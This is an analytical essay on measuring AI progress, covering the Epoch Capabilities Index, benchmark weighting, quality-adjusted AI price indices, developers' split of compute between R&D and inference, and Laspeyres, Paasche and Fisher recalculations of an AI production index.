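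Dollar costs are easy to misuse as a measure of algorithmic progress because they also reflect hardware improvements. Nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier, so the cost has fallen about 600×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides this into 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from using the hardware better, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations. Together they give 40×, or 1.7× a year, compared with 2.5× a year for the full 600×. Multiplying an index that already counts operations by 600 would count the hardware improvements twice.

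Distillation makes an index count the same compute twice. DistilBERT nearly matched BERT with 3% of its compute, so its multiplier relative to BERT is about 33 and its effective compute is about the same as BERT's. An index that adds both runs would show about twice BERT's compute, although the developers used only 3% more. Most of DistilBERT's multiplier comes from BERT's training compute, which the index has already counted. Excluding distilled models would fix the sum, but only for models whose developers disclose the distillation.

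## Capability scores and the weights inside them

A compute multiplier compares two training runs that reach the same performance, so someone has to decide what counts as the same. Hernandez and Brown could use AlexNet's accuracy on one set of images, but language models have improved too fast for a single test to work. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, tend to saturate within one to three years. In its data, GPT-4 scored 92% in 2023 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME in 2025. GSM8K is too easy to measure GPT-5's lead over GPT-4, and OTIS Mock AIME is too hard to measure GPT-4's lead over earlier models.

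A capability index that combines many benchmarks needs a weight for each benchmark, just as a compute index needs a weight for each kind of chip.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It grew out of the method that Ho and colleagues used in 2025 to estimate how fast algorithms were improving. Each model has one number, its capability. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* connects them with a formula from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who sat different papers:

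expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly the expected score changes around that point. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning coding tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
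|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. A benchmark is hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model is capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. This is circular but workable, because models tested on several benchmarks put them on a common scale. For example, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which is evidence that OTIS Mock AIME is much harder. The fit uses only test scores, not release dates or training compute, so analysts can safely compare the results with compute.

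Epoch AI adjusts some scores before fitting. Where guessing would earn marks, it rescales the scores so that random guessing scores zero. It also corrects for faulty questions, as its *Included benchmarks* explains. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, 43% of the questions in the first three tiers had errors, so a score of 57% there counts as 100%.

Nobody at Epoch AI picks the weights of the benchmarks. They come out of the fit, mainly through the slopes. By the usual rule that precise evidence should count for more, the pull of one score on a model's estimated capability is roughly proportional to

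slope² × p × (1 − p) ÷ noise²

where p is the expected score and noise is the typical random error on that benchmark. For a model at 145, p is close to 50% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI. If the two are equally noisy, ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much, because (0.21 ÷ 0.08)² is 6.9. A model at 165 should score 98% on ARC-AGI and 83% on WeirdML, and WeirdML then counts about 1.3 times as much as ARC-AGI. The weights therefore differ from model to model, and a benchmark that has become too easy loses its influence without anyone removing it. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, since the rest of its scores would say little about its capability.

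A steep slope also reduces the effect of an error in a score. Anthropic reported 65% for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, while Epoch AI measured 55% and attributed the gap to test settings. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 53% and 40%. That gap would correspond to 2.6 points of capability on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, compared with 6.7 on one as shallow as WeirdML.

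### A scale set by two models

The fit determines only the models' relative positions, because adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would not change any expected score. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to them. It still uses these two reference points but says it may revisit them as new models and benchmarks come in.

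Epoch AI set the ECI scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, but it could just as well have chosen 30 and 50. GPT-5's 15% higher score therefore does not mean it is 15% more capable, and multiplying a model's compute by a ratio of ECI scores would be meaningless. Differences between scores are meaningful, because ten more points multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2.2 on WeirdML, wherever on the scale the model starts. That regularity comes from the formula used to calculate the scores, and a different formula could put the same models in the same order with different gaps between them.

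Adding a benchmark can change old scores because Epoch AI refits everything. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that values may shift slightly even for models with no new results. The table compares an older set of scores, covering models up to September 2025, with the scores of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Older score | September 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 130 |
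| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 137.6 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 150 |

Between the older and newer scores, Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, went from 15 points behind GPT-5 to 9 points behind. New test results for Kimi K2 may explain much of that change. Kimi K2 also overtook GPT-4.5, and o3 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro. An analyst estimating how much less compute Kimi K2 needed to match GPT-4.5 would have found that it fell short of GPT-4.5 in the older scores and was clearly ahead in the newer ones.

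These scores will probably change again. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report of 4 November 2026 in which Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry switched the index to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. They said they made the switch to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

### Weights chosen by hand

Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index MIRI used for its estimate of catch-up progress, chooses its weights itself. The index is a weighted average of benchmark results. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these weights for version 5.0.1, from November 2026:

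| Category (25% each) | Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Multi-week business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
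| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks on the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not guessing wrongly | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

Anyone can read these weights and disagree with them, which is harder with weights that come from a statistical fit. But the published percentages don't show how much each benchmark affects the gaps between models, because that also depends on how widely the scores vary. A benchmark with a 5% weight can separate models by 3 index points if their scores range from 20% to 80%, while one with a 15% weight can separate them by only 1.5 points if their scores range from 60% to 70%.

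Artificial Analysis sets the spread of AA-Briefcase scores directly. It gives models Elo-style ratings by comparing their work in pairs, then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. At the published weight of 15%, a lead of 200 rating points is worth 1.5 index points. Dividing by 1,000 would double that to 3 points without changing the published weight.

Artificial Analysis also replaces benchmarks often. It published eight versions of the index between June and November 2026. Of the ten benchmarks in January's version 4.0, only AA-Omniscience, CritPt and Terminal-Bench remain, all in newer editions.

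Each large change breaks the series. When version 4.0 replaced version 3.0, the top score fell from 73 to 50, which VentureBeat describes as a deliberate recalibration to leave room for improvement. Gemini 3 Pro also fell from joint first to third, although the model had not changed. Aigazine reported it tied with GPT-5.2 at 73 on the old version, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 70. The Decoder reported GPT-5.2 at 50, Claude Opus 4.5 at 49 and Gemini 3 Pro at 48 on the new one.

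In June 2026, version 4.1 dropped one benchmark, replaced or upgraded three others and gave more weight to tasks that models carry out as agents. The version 4.0 scores in the table come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), except for Kimi K2.6's, which comes from lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). The version 4.1 scores come from Artificial Analysis.

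| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Distance behind Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | 1 → 1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | 7 → 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | 7 → 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | 10 → 12 |

The ranking of models barely changed between versions 4.0 and 4.1, but the best American model's lead over two Chinese models nearly doubled in a few days. Joining the two versions into one series would also wrongly suggest that AI had stopped improving. Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 with a score of 60, which is lower than Claude Opus 4.8's score on version 4.0, but Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by four points when both took the same tests.

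### When an index uses the distances

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how a change of benchmarks affects a growth rate. To estimate how fast the price of AI had fallen for a given level of capability, Zhu used a capability scale with the same general form as ECI, with a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The scale uses 4,605 scores for 782 models, and Zhu joined it to 21,024 posted per-token prices for models that companies sell to software developers.

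Statistical agencies often measure inflation with a matched-model index, which follows the price of the same product from month to month. By this method, AI prices fell about 7% a year (0.07 in natural logarithms) between January 2025 and July 2026. The method misses most of the improvement because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

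Zhu's main index is hedonic, meaning it adjusts prices for quality. A regression estimates how much price rises with capability, and then how much prices fell at constant capability. Quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline came from the models getting better.

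The decline was uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, since newer models may use more tokens to do the same job. Zhu could not tell whether this price had risen or fallen, because the only token counts came from the summer of 2026. All the prices are list prices, which leave out discounts.

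Old and new models have mostly been tested on different benchmarks, so Zhu's scale depends on ten anchor benchmarks to link them. Each anchor has at least ten scores from before 1 July 2024 and at least ten from after, and still separates the newer models. Zhu fitted the anchors first, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while fitting everything else, so a fault in an anchor affects the whole scale.

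Zhu then audited the anchors for signs that developers had trained models on the test questions. One test checked whether a benchmark behaved differently for models from different release years, after allowing for scores bunching near 100%. It could be applied to nine of the ten anchors and flagged six: MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC AI2, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag and GSM8K. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but so might other differences between older and newer models.

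Zhu's planned main test compares models released before and after a benchmark's publication. Zhu could apply it to only three anchors, because the other seven are older than nearly all the models. An appendix shows that it flagged all three (WeirdML, OTIS Mock AIME and METR's time horizons), and none of them is among the six. MATH Level 5 was the only anchor not flagged, and Zhu could run only one of the two tests on it. Removing the six shows how sensitive the scale is to them, but the remaining scale still includes three flagged anchors.

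When Zhu removed the six and refitted the scale, the ranking of 496 models hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.998, where 1 means an identical order), but the price index changed a great deal. The table shows the yearly fall in log price under three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates.

| Treatment of errors | All ten anchors | Without the six | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
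| Random draws from each model's plausible range (planned in advance) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Imprecise estimates pulled towards the average (regression calibration) | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

Removing the flagged anchors cut the measured fall by about half under the second and third treatments. Under the first, the reduction was small enough to be chance, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.67. But that treatment already weakens the estimated link between price and capability, so the removal had less to reduce. All six rates are more than four times the matched-model rate, although two of the three estimated without the flagged anchors have intervals that include no fall.

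A growth rate can change while the ranking stays the same. In an invented example, model A costs $1 and model B costs $2. A year later, model C comes out, which is better than B and also costs $2.

- Suppose the scale puts A at 1, B at 2 and C at 3. One point of capability doubles the price, so C "should" cost $4. At $2, the quality-adjusted price has halved.
- Now suppose a different set of benchmarks puts A at 1, B at 3 and C at 4. Doubling the price now takes two points, so C should cost about $2.83, and the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 29%.

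Both scales rank the models in the order A, B, C. In Zhu's data, too, the change came from the price of a point of capability. If the estimates are treated as exact, the average gain in capability rose only slightly, from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations, while the typical rise in log price per standard deviation of capability fell from 1.00 to 0.48.

A rank correlation depends only on order, so it can't detect a scale that stretches some distances and shrinks others. Order is enough for choosing the best model, but estimating a compute multiplier also requires accurate distances. The leading models gain about 0.6 units a year on the scale behind Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6× a year. If that scale overstated distances at the top by a tenth relative to those among the Llama models used to estimate the slope, 6× would become about 4×.

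ECI may have the same weakness. Its list of benchmarks with developer-reported scores includes five of the six that Zhu flagged, all but GPQA Diamond. Zhu's scale and ECI have a rank correlation of 0.930 across 504 models, but that measures agreement about the order of the models, not the distances between them. Epoch AI publishes its code, so an outsider could refit ECI without the five flagged benchmarks and see how much the distances change.

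### Has capability growth sped up?

A claim about acceleration compares two growth rates, so it depends entirely on the distances between scores. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year compared with 8. In September 2026, Epoch AI grouped the models by type instead and found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the non-reasoning models that led before them.

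The two sets of ECI scores in the earlier table give similar rates of improvement. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the older scores rise 5.5 points a year and the newer ones 5.8. From o1-mini, OpenAI's first small reasoning model, to GPT-5, the older scores rise 14.6 points a year and the newer ones 14.8. A year of new benchmarks and results changed Kimi K2's score by almost six points but barely changed these two rates. This is a fairly weak check on the rates, because both sets of scores rely on many of the same old benchmarks.

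The slower early rate also depends a lot on GPT-4's score. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release, longer than any model since. Its 90% interval in the September data runs from 120.8 to 130.1. A score at the bottom of that range would raise the early rate to about 8.6 points a year, and a score at the top would lower it to about 3.9. Growth after 2024 is faster in either case, by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 3.6.

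The research group METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can usually complete. Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. When ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that had held throughout, time horizon growth would have sped up by about 90% when ECI growth rose from 8 to 15 points a year. Both measures show faster progress, but the speedup in ECI is about twice as large.

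In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested four measures and found an acceleration in three. The fourth, an index built from WeirdML V2, was best fitted by a single straight line. Epoch AI suggested that developers have been training for conditions unlike the benchmark's, which allows five attempts and no outside tools. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. Both explanations are plausible, but if the first is right, some of the acceleration elsewhere may reflect which skills the benchmarks reward. If newer tests lean towards the long, multi-step problems that reasoning models are good at, a scale built on those tests will put reasoning models further ahead.

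The estimated acceleration also depends on where the "after" period starts. Anthropic has looked for a more recent acceleration using its own version of ECI, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne's notes on the company's report about Claude Mythos Preview, reports that growth sped up by 1.86× if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5 and by 4.28× if it came at Claude Opus 4.6, a few months later. With so few models after the break, one high score can determine the slope.

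The evidence that the leading models improved faster after 2024 is fairly good, but the speedup could be anywhere from 1.4× to well over 2×. Any estimate of algorithmic progress for 2025 based on ECI's 14 points a year depends on the size of that speedup.

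## Adding training and inference together

Effective compute and capability scores describe finished models, but the training runs that produce those models use only a small part of the world's AI computing. Developers also run experiments, generate training data, train models they never release and answer users' requests. A wider index has to add these activities up, but they have no common unit because training produces a better model and inference produces answers.

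Economists usually combine different quantities by weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. If a company spends $3 on training for every $1 on inference, a doubling of its training counts three times as much as a doubling of its inference. This is equivalent to weighting the quantities by price, since spending is price times quantity. Companies don't sell their training runs, so the cost of the chips' time has to be used in place of a price.

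### What developers spend their compute on

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The estimate relies on news reports of documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models OpenAI released or announced, such as GPT-4.5.

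*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the stock market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to check whether other companies follow the same pattern. It converts the training compute of each released model into dollars, with assumed ranges for chip utilisation and rental prices. Final runs came to 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

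Final runs probably have a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often, such as between runs or while someone debugs a failed job. Suppose final runs account for 10% of spending and use chips at 30% of peak speed, while everything else uses them at 15%. Final runs would then perform about 18% of the operations.

The split between R&D and inference also varies a lot between companies. The table's 2025 figures come from Epoch AI. The 2026 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, an analysis of that filing.

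| Company | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

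The companies divide compute between training and inference differently. When Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, Anthropic pays for the compute, so it appears in Anthropic's inference figure. OpenAI's figure excludes the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in Microsoft products, because OpenAI did not pay for it. Epoch AI thinks this compute could be as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. If OpenAI's compute is half R&D and half inference, adding that quarter would raise the inference share to 60%. Anthropic's R&D figure includes its own employees' use of Claude, even though the chips are running inference.

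The shares can also change quickly. According to Tom's Hardware, serving paying customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes OpenAI's compute as roughly evenly divided in 2025, after inference took only about a quarter of spending in 2024.

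OpenAI's accounts show a much smaller shift. Its cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of serving users, rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025, while R&D spending rose from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion (Jacobs, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*). Cost of revenue therefore rose from 25% to 28% of the two combined. The shift may be smaller because the R&D figure includes salaries and other costs as well as compute.

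A developer's split between training and inference doesn't depend on demand alone. Anthropic's filing describes customers wanting more compute than the company had, so the share used to serve them partly reflects how Anthropic chose to ration it.

All of these companies develop models, but others use most AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest goes to smaller developers, companies running open models, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements, among other things. If the five used 45% of all compute and put 60% of it into R&D, while everyone else put in 25% of theirs, R&D would use 41% of the world's AI compute. Nobody has published a measured figure.

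### From electricity to spending

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) builds an index of US AI production for 2023 to 2025 that combines training and inference.

The calculation begins with projections of how much electricity AI data centers use. For a given mix of chips, computing is proportional to the power consumed, so electricity can be converted into hours of work for each type of chip using the chip's power rating and its share of the stock. Multiplying the hours by a rental price gives spending, and multiplying them by the chip's speed gives H100e.

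As a rough example, one megawatt-hour of data center electricity supplies the chips with about 500 kilowatt-hours, because a data center draws about twice as much power as its chips. That runs H100s, at 700 watts each, for 714 chip-hours, which cost about $1,430 at a typical rent of $2 an hour. If the chips are A100s, at 400 watts each, the same electricity gives 1,250 chip-hours, but these count as only 400 H100e-hours because an A100 has a weight of 0.32. An error in the assumed mix of chips therefore changes the result even if the electricity figure is right.

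By this method, US spending on AI compute was $36.9 billion in 2023, $90.5 billion in 2024 and $219.2 billion in 2025. Compute rose from 1.09 million H100e to 3.41 million and then 10.7 million. Spending per H100e fell from about $34,000 in 2023 to $20,500 in 2025.

That fall comes entirely from newer chips arriving, because Korinek and McKelvey hold the rent of each type of chip constant. Their spending series is therefore closer to a count of chips weighted by fixed rents than to a record of what companies paid. Actual rents change, and Epoch AI mentions that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026.

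As a check, Korinek and McKelvey also estimated spending from chip sales. This method covers the whole world and gives growth of 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025, compared with 145% and 142% for the United States. They consider the two methods consistent after allowing for the difference in geography. The 2025 figures are fairly close, but geography would have to account for a large gap in 2024.

Next they divide the compute between training and inference. They count experiments, synthetic data and all other R&D as training, so the category is much broader than final training runs. They have almost no data on the split, so they assume an equal one in every year, which they describe as based on anecdotal evidence.

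### Two adjustments for better algorithms

For inference, Korinek and McKelvey use the prices per million tokens that companies charge software developers. Their data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many companies, with models grouped into tiers by performance. In each tier, they follow the price of the cheapest model. A new top tier enters the index a month after it first appears because it has no earlier price to compare with.

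At a fixed level of performance, the price per token fell about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens each year. But models' answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times as long each year. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as much useful output each year (35 / 2.2), equivalent to a price fall of 94% a year.

They then multiply the growth in inference *spending* by this factor:

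inference growth in 2024 = 2.45 × 15.9 = 38.98

For training, they start from the growth in *compute* and multiply it by Ho and colleagues' 3× a year for better algorithms. The exact factor implied by Korinek and McKelvey's results is 2.83:

training growth in 2024 = 3.12 × 2.83 = 8.82

Using spending for inference and compute for training avoids counting hardware improvements twice. Token prices fall partly because newer chips do more work per dollar, so the 15.9 already includes better hardware. The training multiplier leaves hardware out. Starting from compute for inference as well would raise inference growth from 39× to almost 50×.

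Only the training half of this index depends on H100e, so the weights for chips and number formats matter less than one might expect. For inference, lower prices should already reflect the gains in memory and chip-to-chip links that H100e leaves out.

The inference half has a different weakness. It uses the fall in prices to convert a rise in costs into growth in output, which works only if sellers' profit margins stay about the same. Korinek and McKelvey consider this reasonable because AI companies seemed to have positive but modest margins. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic kept 12% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2025, and 85% a year later, so each dollar it spent on serving brought in about six times as much revenue. If every seller's margin had risen that much, a calculation like Korinek and McKelvey's would have understated the growth in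 output by a factor of about six. The true error for 2024 and 2025 is probably much smaller, since their prices are for the cheapest model in each tier, where competition is likely to be strongest.

### The published results

The table gives the results as growth factors, so that 23.9 means 23.9 times as much as the year before, or growth of 2,290%.

| Growth factor | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 2.45 | 2.42 |
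| Compute (H100e) | 3.12 | 3.14 |
| Inference, adjusted for quality | 38.98 | 38.54 |
| Training, adjusted for quality | 8.82 | 8.88 |
| AI production, adjusted for quality | 23.9 | 23.7 |

The two years look almost identical largely because the method applies the same price decline and training multiplier to both, so they are not two independent observations of growth at this rate.

The last row is the average of the two above it. Korinek and McKelvey describe this step as weighting the two kinds of growth by their shares of spending. With equal shares, the result is (38.98 + 8.82) ÷ 2 = 23.9. A simple average is one of several standard ways to combine the two, and the choice of method makes a big difference here.

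### Old prices or new prices

Suppose that in 2023 the country bought one unit of inference and one unit of training, each for $1. In 2024 it bought 38.98 units of inference and 8.82 of training. Spending on each rose to $2.45, so the price of a unit fell to 6.3 cents for inference and 27.8 cents for training.

At 2023 prices, the 2024 purchases are worth $47.80 and the 2023 purchases $2, so output grew 23.9×. At 2024 prices, the 2024 purchases are worth $4.90 and the 2023 purchases 34 cents, so output grew 14.4×. Growth is lower at 2024 prices because inference, which grew more than training, also became much cheaper relative to training and so counts for less.

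Statisticians call the index with old prices a Laspeyres index and the one with new prices a Paasche index, after two German economists of the nineteenth century:

Laspeyres = sum of (old price × new quantity) ÷ sum of (old price × old quantity)

Paasche = sum of (new price × new quantity) ÷ sum of (new price × old quantity)

Prices of a "unit" of training are awkward to define, so it is easier to work with shares of spending and growth factors. With two activities, the same formulas become

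Laspeyres = (old share of inference × growth of inference) + (old share of training × growth of training)

Paasche = 1 ÷ (new share of inference ÷ growth of inference + new share of training ÷ growth of training)

The Laspeyres index is an ordinary average. The Paasche index is a harmonic average, which a slow-growing component pulls down much harder.

Neither set of prices has a better claim than the other. When something becomes cheap, people buy a lot more of it, including for uses that would not have been worth the old price. Valuing all of those purchases at the old price tends to exaggerate the gain, and valuing them at the new price tends to understate it. The American economist Irving Fisher recommended taking the geometric mean of the two:

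Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

### The 2024 figure recalculated

The recalculation below uses Korinek and McKelvey's 2024 growth figures for inference and training, and changes only the formula and the share of spending that goes to training. Korinek and McKelvey did not publish this recalculation. Within each row, the share is the same in 2023 and 2024.

| Training's share of spending | Laspeyres (old shares) | Paasche (new shares) | Fisher |
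|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29.9 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
| 50% | 23.9 | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| 70% | 17.9 | 11.5 | 14.3 |

With spending split equally between training and inference, changing the formula from Laspeyres to Fisher lowers the 2024 result from 23.9× to 18.5×. Raising training's share to 70%, close to OpenAI's in 2024, lowers the Laspeyres result to 17.9×. The table's results range from 11.5× to 29.9×, although every cell uses the same growth for inference and the same growth for training.

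The Laspeyres and Paasche indices would hardly differ in an ordinary economy. If half of spending went to a product whose output grew 2% and half to one whose output grew 6%, they would differ by 0.04%. But in 2024 the growth factor for inference was 4.4 times that for training, and the Laspeyres index is 66% higher than the Paasche.

The adjustments for algorithms cause most of that gap, since spending on training and inference is assumed to grow at the same rate. If the adjustment for training were 10× a year, Ho's later guess for all of training, instead of 2.83×, training would grow 31×. The Laspeyres index would then be 35.1 and the Paasche 34.7, so the choice of formula would barely matter.

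A different price index can push the results the other way. Zhu's index, which covers a slightly later period, has prices falling about 40% a year. Using it would cut the growth of inference from 39× to about 4×, less than the growth of training, and put the combined index between 5.6× and 6.5×. Zhu's index averages over the models on sale, while Korinek and McKelvey's follows a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. Some users do that, but those who pay for the newest model see much smaller price cuts.

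Korinek and McKelvey argue that their central finding, very fast growth, holds under reasonable changes to the assumptions. That seems right, since even 5.6× is more than twice the growth in spending. The "2,000%" in their headline is much less secure, because the Fisher index falls below it even with their own deflators and equal shares.

### When the shares move during the year

Each row of the recalculation holds the shares fixed from one year to the next, but they may change a lot. Epoch AI's figures imply a shift of about 24 percentage points for OpenAI between 2024 and 2025, although OpenAI's accounts show only about 3. At Anthropic, the upper limit on the share that went to serving customers fell by 17 points in a year. A large shift affects each activity's growth as well as its weight.

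Suppose training's share of US compute spending was 70% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, roughly the shift that Epoch AI's figures suggest for OpenAI. Using Korinek and McKelvey's totals:

- Spending on inference rises from $27.1 billion to $109.6 billion, or 4.04×. Multiplied by 15.9, inference output grows 64×.
- Compute for training rises from 2.39 million to 5.35 million H100e, or 2.24×. Multiplied by 2.83, training output grows 6.3×.
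- The Laspeyres index is 0.3 × 64 + 0.7 × 6.3, which comes to 23.7.
- The Paasche index is 11.5 and the Fisher index 16.5.

The Laspeyres figure is the same 23.7 that Korinek and McKelvey published for 2025 using an equal split between training and inference in both years. Inference starts with a smaller share in this example but grows faster, and the two effects cancel exactly. The Paasche index does depend on the starting shares. With equal shares in both years, it would have been 14.4 in 2025, and the Fisher index would have been 18.5.

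Comparing the published index with one that used the correct 2024 shares could give the false impression that the old shares don't matter. The growth rate depends on the split in both years, so an index maker with only one good measurement of the split would still not know the growth rate to within 10%.

### A Fisher index for "AI GDP"

Korinek and McKelvey themselves use a Fisher index in another part of the paper. They imagine that all the data centers and AI laboratories are on an island, with people and power stations elsewhere. The island sells AI services to the rest of the economy, invests in new models, and imports electricity and labour. Its "AI GDP" is what is left after paying for the imports.

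Counting training as investment follows national statisticians' 2008 agreement to treat R&D as the creation of an asset rather than as a running cost. Training in 2024 therefore adds to AI GDP that year, and the services the new model provides add to it later. Korinek and McKelvey assume that revenue from AI services is 1.5 times the cost of inference compute.

AI GDP was $102.5 billion in 2024, which is $45.2 billion for training plus $67.8 billion for services, minus $5.9 billion for power and $4.7 billion for labour. It was $41.9 billion in 2023 and $250.7 billion in 2025, and the 2025 figure is about the size of the US airline industry's revenue.

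A chained Fisher index, the type the US Bureau of Economic Analysis uses for GDP, removes price changes, with a separate deflator for each component. With 2023 set to 100, the index reaches 2,700 in 2024 and 74,445 in 2025. AI GDP therefore grew 27× in 2024, while AI production grew 23.9×.

Korinek and McKelvey attribute the difference to electricity and labour, which grew much more slowly than output. But their two figures also use different formulas. Production grew only 18.5× on a Fisher basis, so the gap is much wider than it looks. The assumed markup explains some of the gap, because it raises inference's share of the island's output from 50% to 60%, which alone would lift the Fisher index from 18.5 to about 21.

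AI GDP for 2025 is $31.2 trillion in 2023 dollars, more than all of US GDP in 2023. The calculation is correct, but nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so the figure is no guide to how large AI is compared with the rest of the economy. The current-dollar figure, $250.7 billion, is much better for that comparison.

### Output and usefulness

Free services usually don't appear in revenue statistics because there is no sale to record. An index that starts from electricity use includes them, since a chip uses power whether or not the user pays. This is one of the better arguments for Korinek and McKelvey's approach, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots without paying.

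It also means that the index counts low-value work as if it were worth as much as any other work. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that benchmark scores may be a poor guide to economic usefulness, and that people often use a powerful model for a simple task. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) makes the related point that faster and more capable AI may be worth a lot to users up to some level and much less beyond it, so 2,000% growth in output doesn't imply 2,000% growth in value.

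Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US real GDP would have grown 2 percentage points more in 2024 and 4 points more in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed into final products. They offer these figures as an upper bound and don't claim that AI is already distorting the headline statistics.

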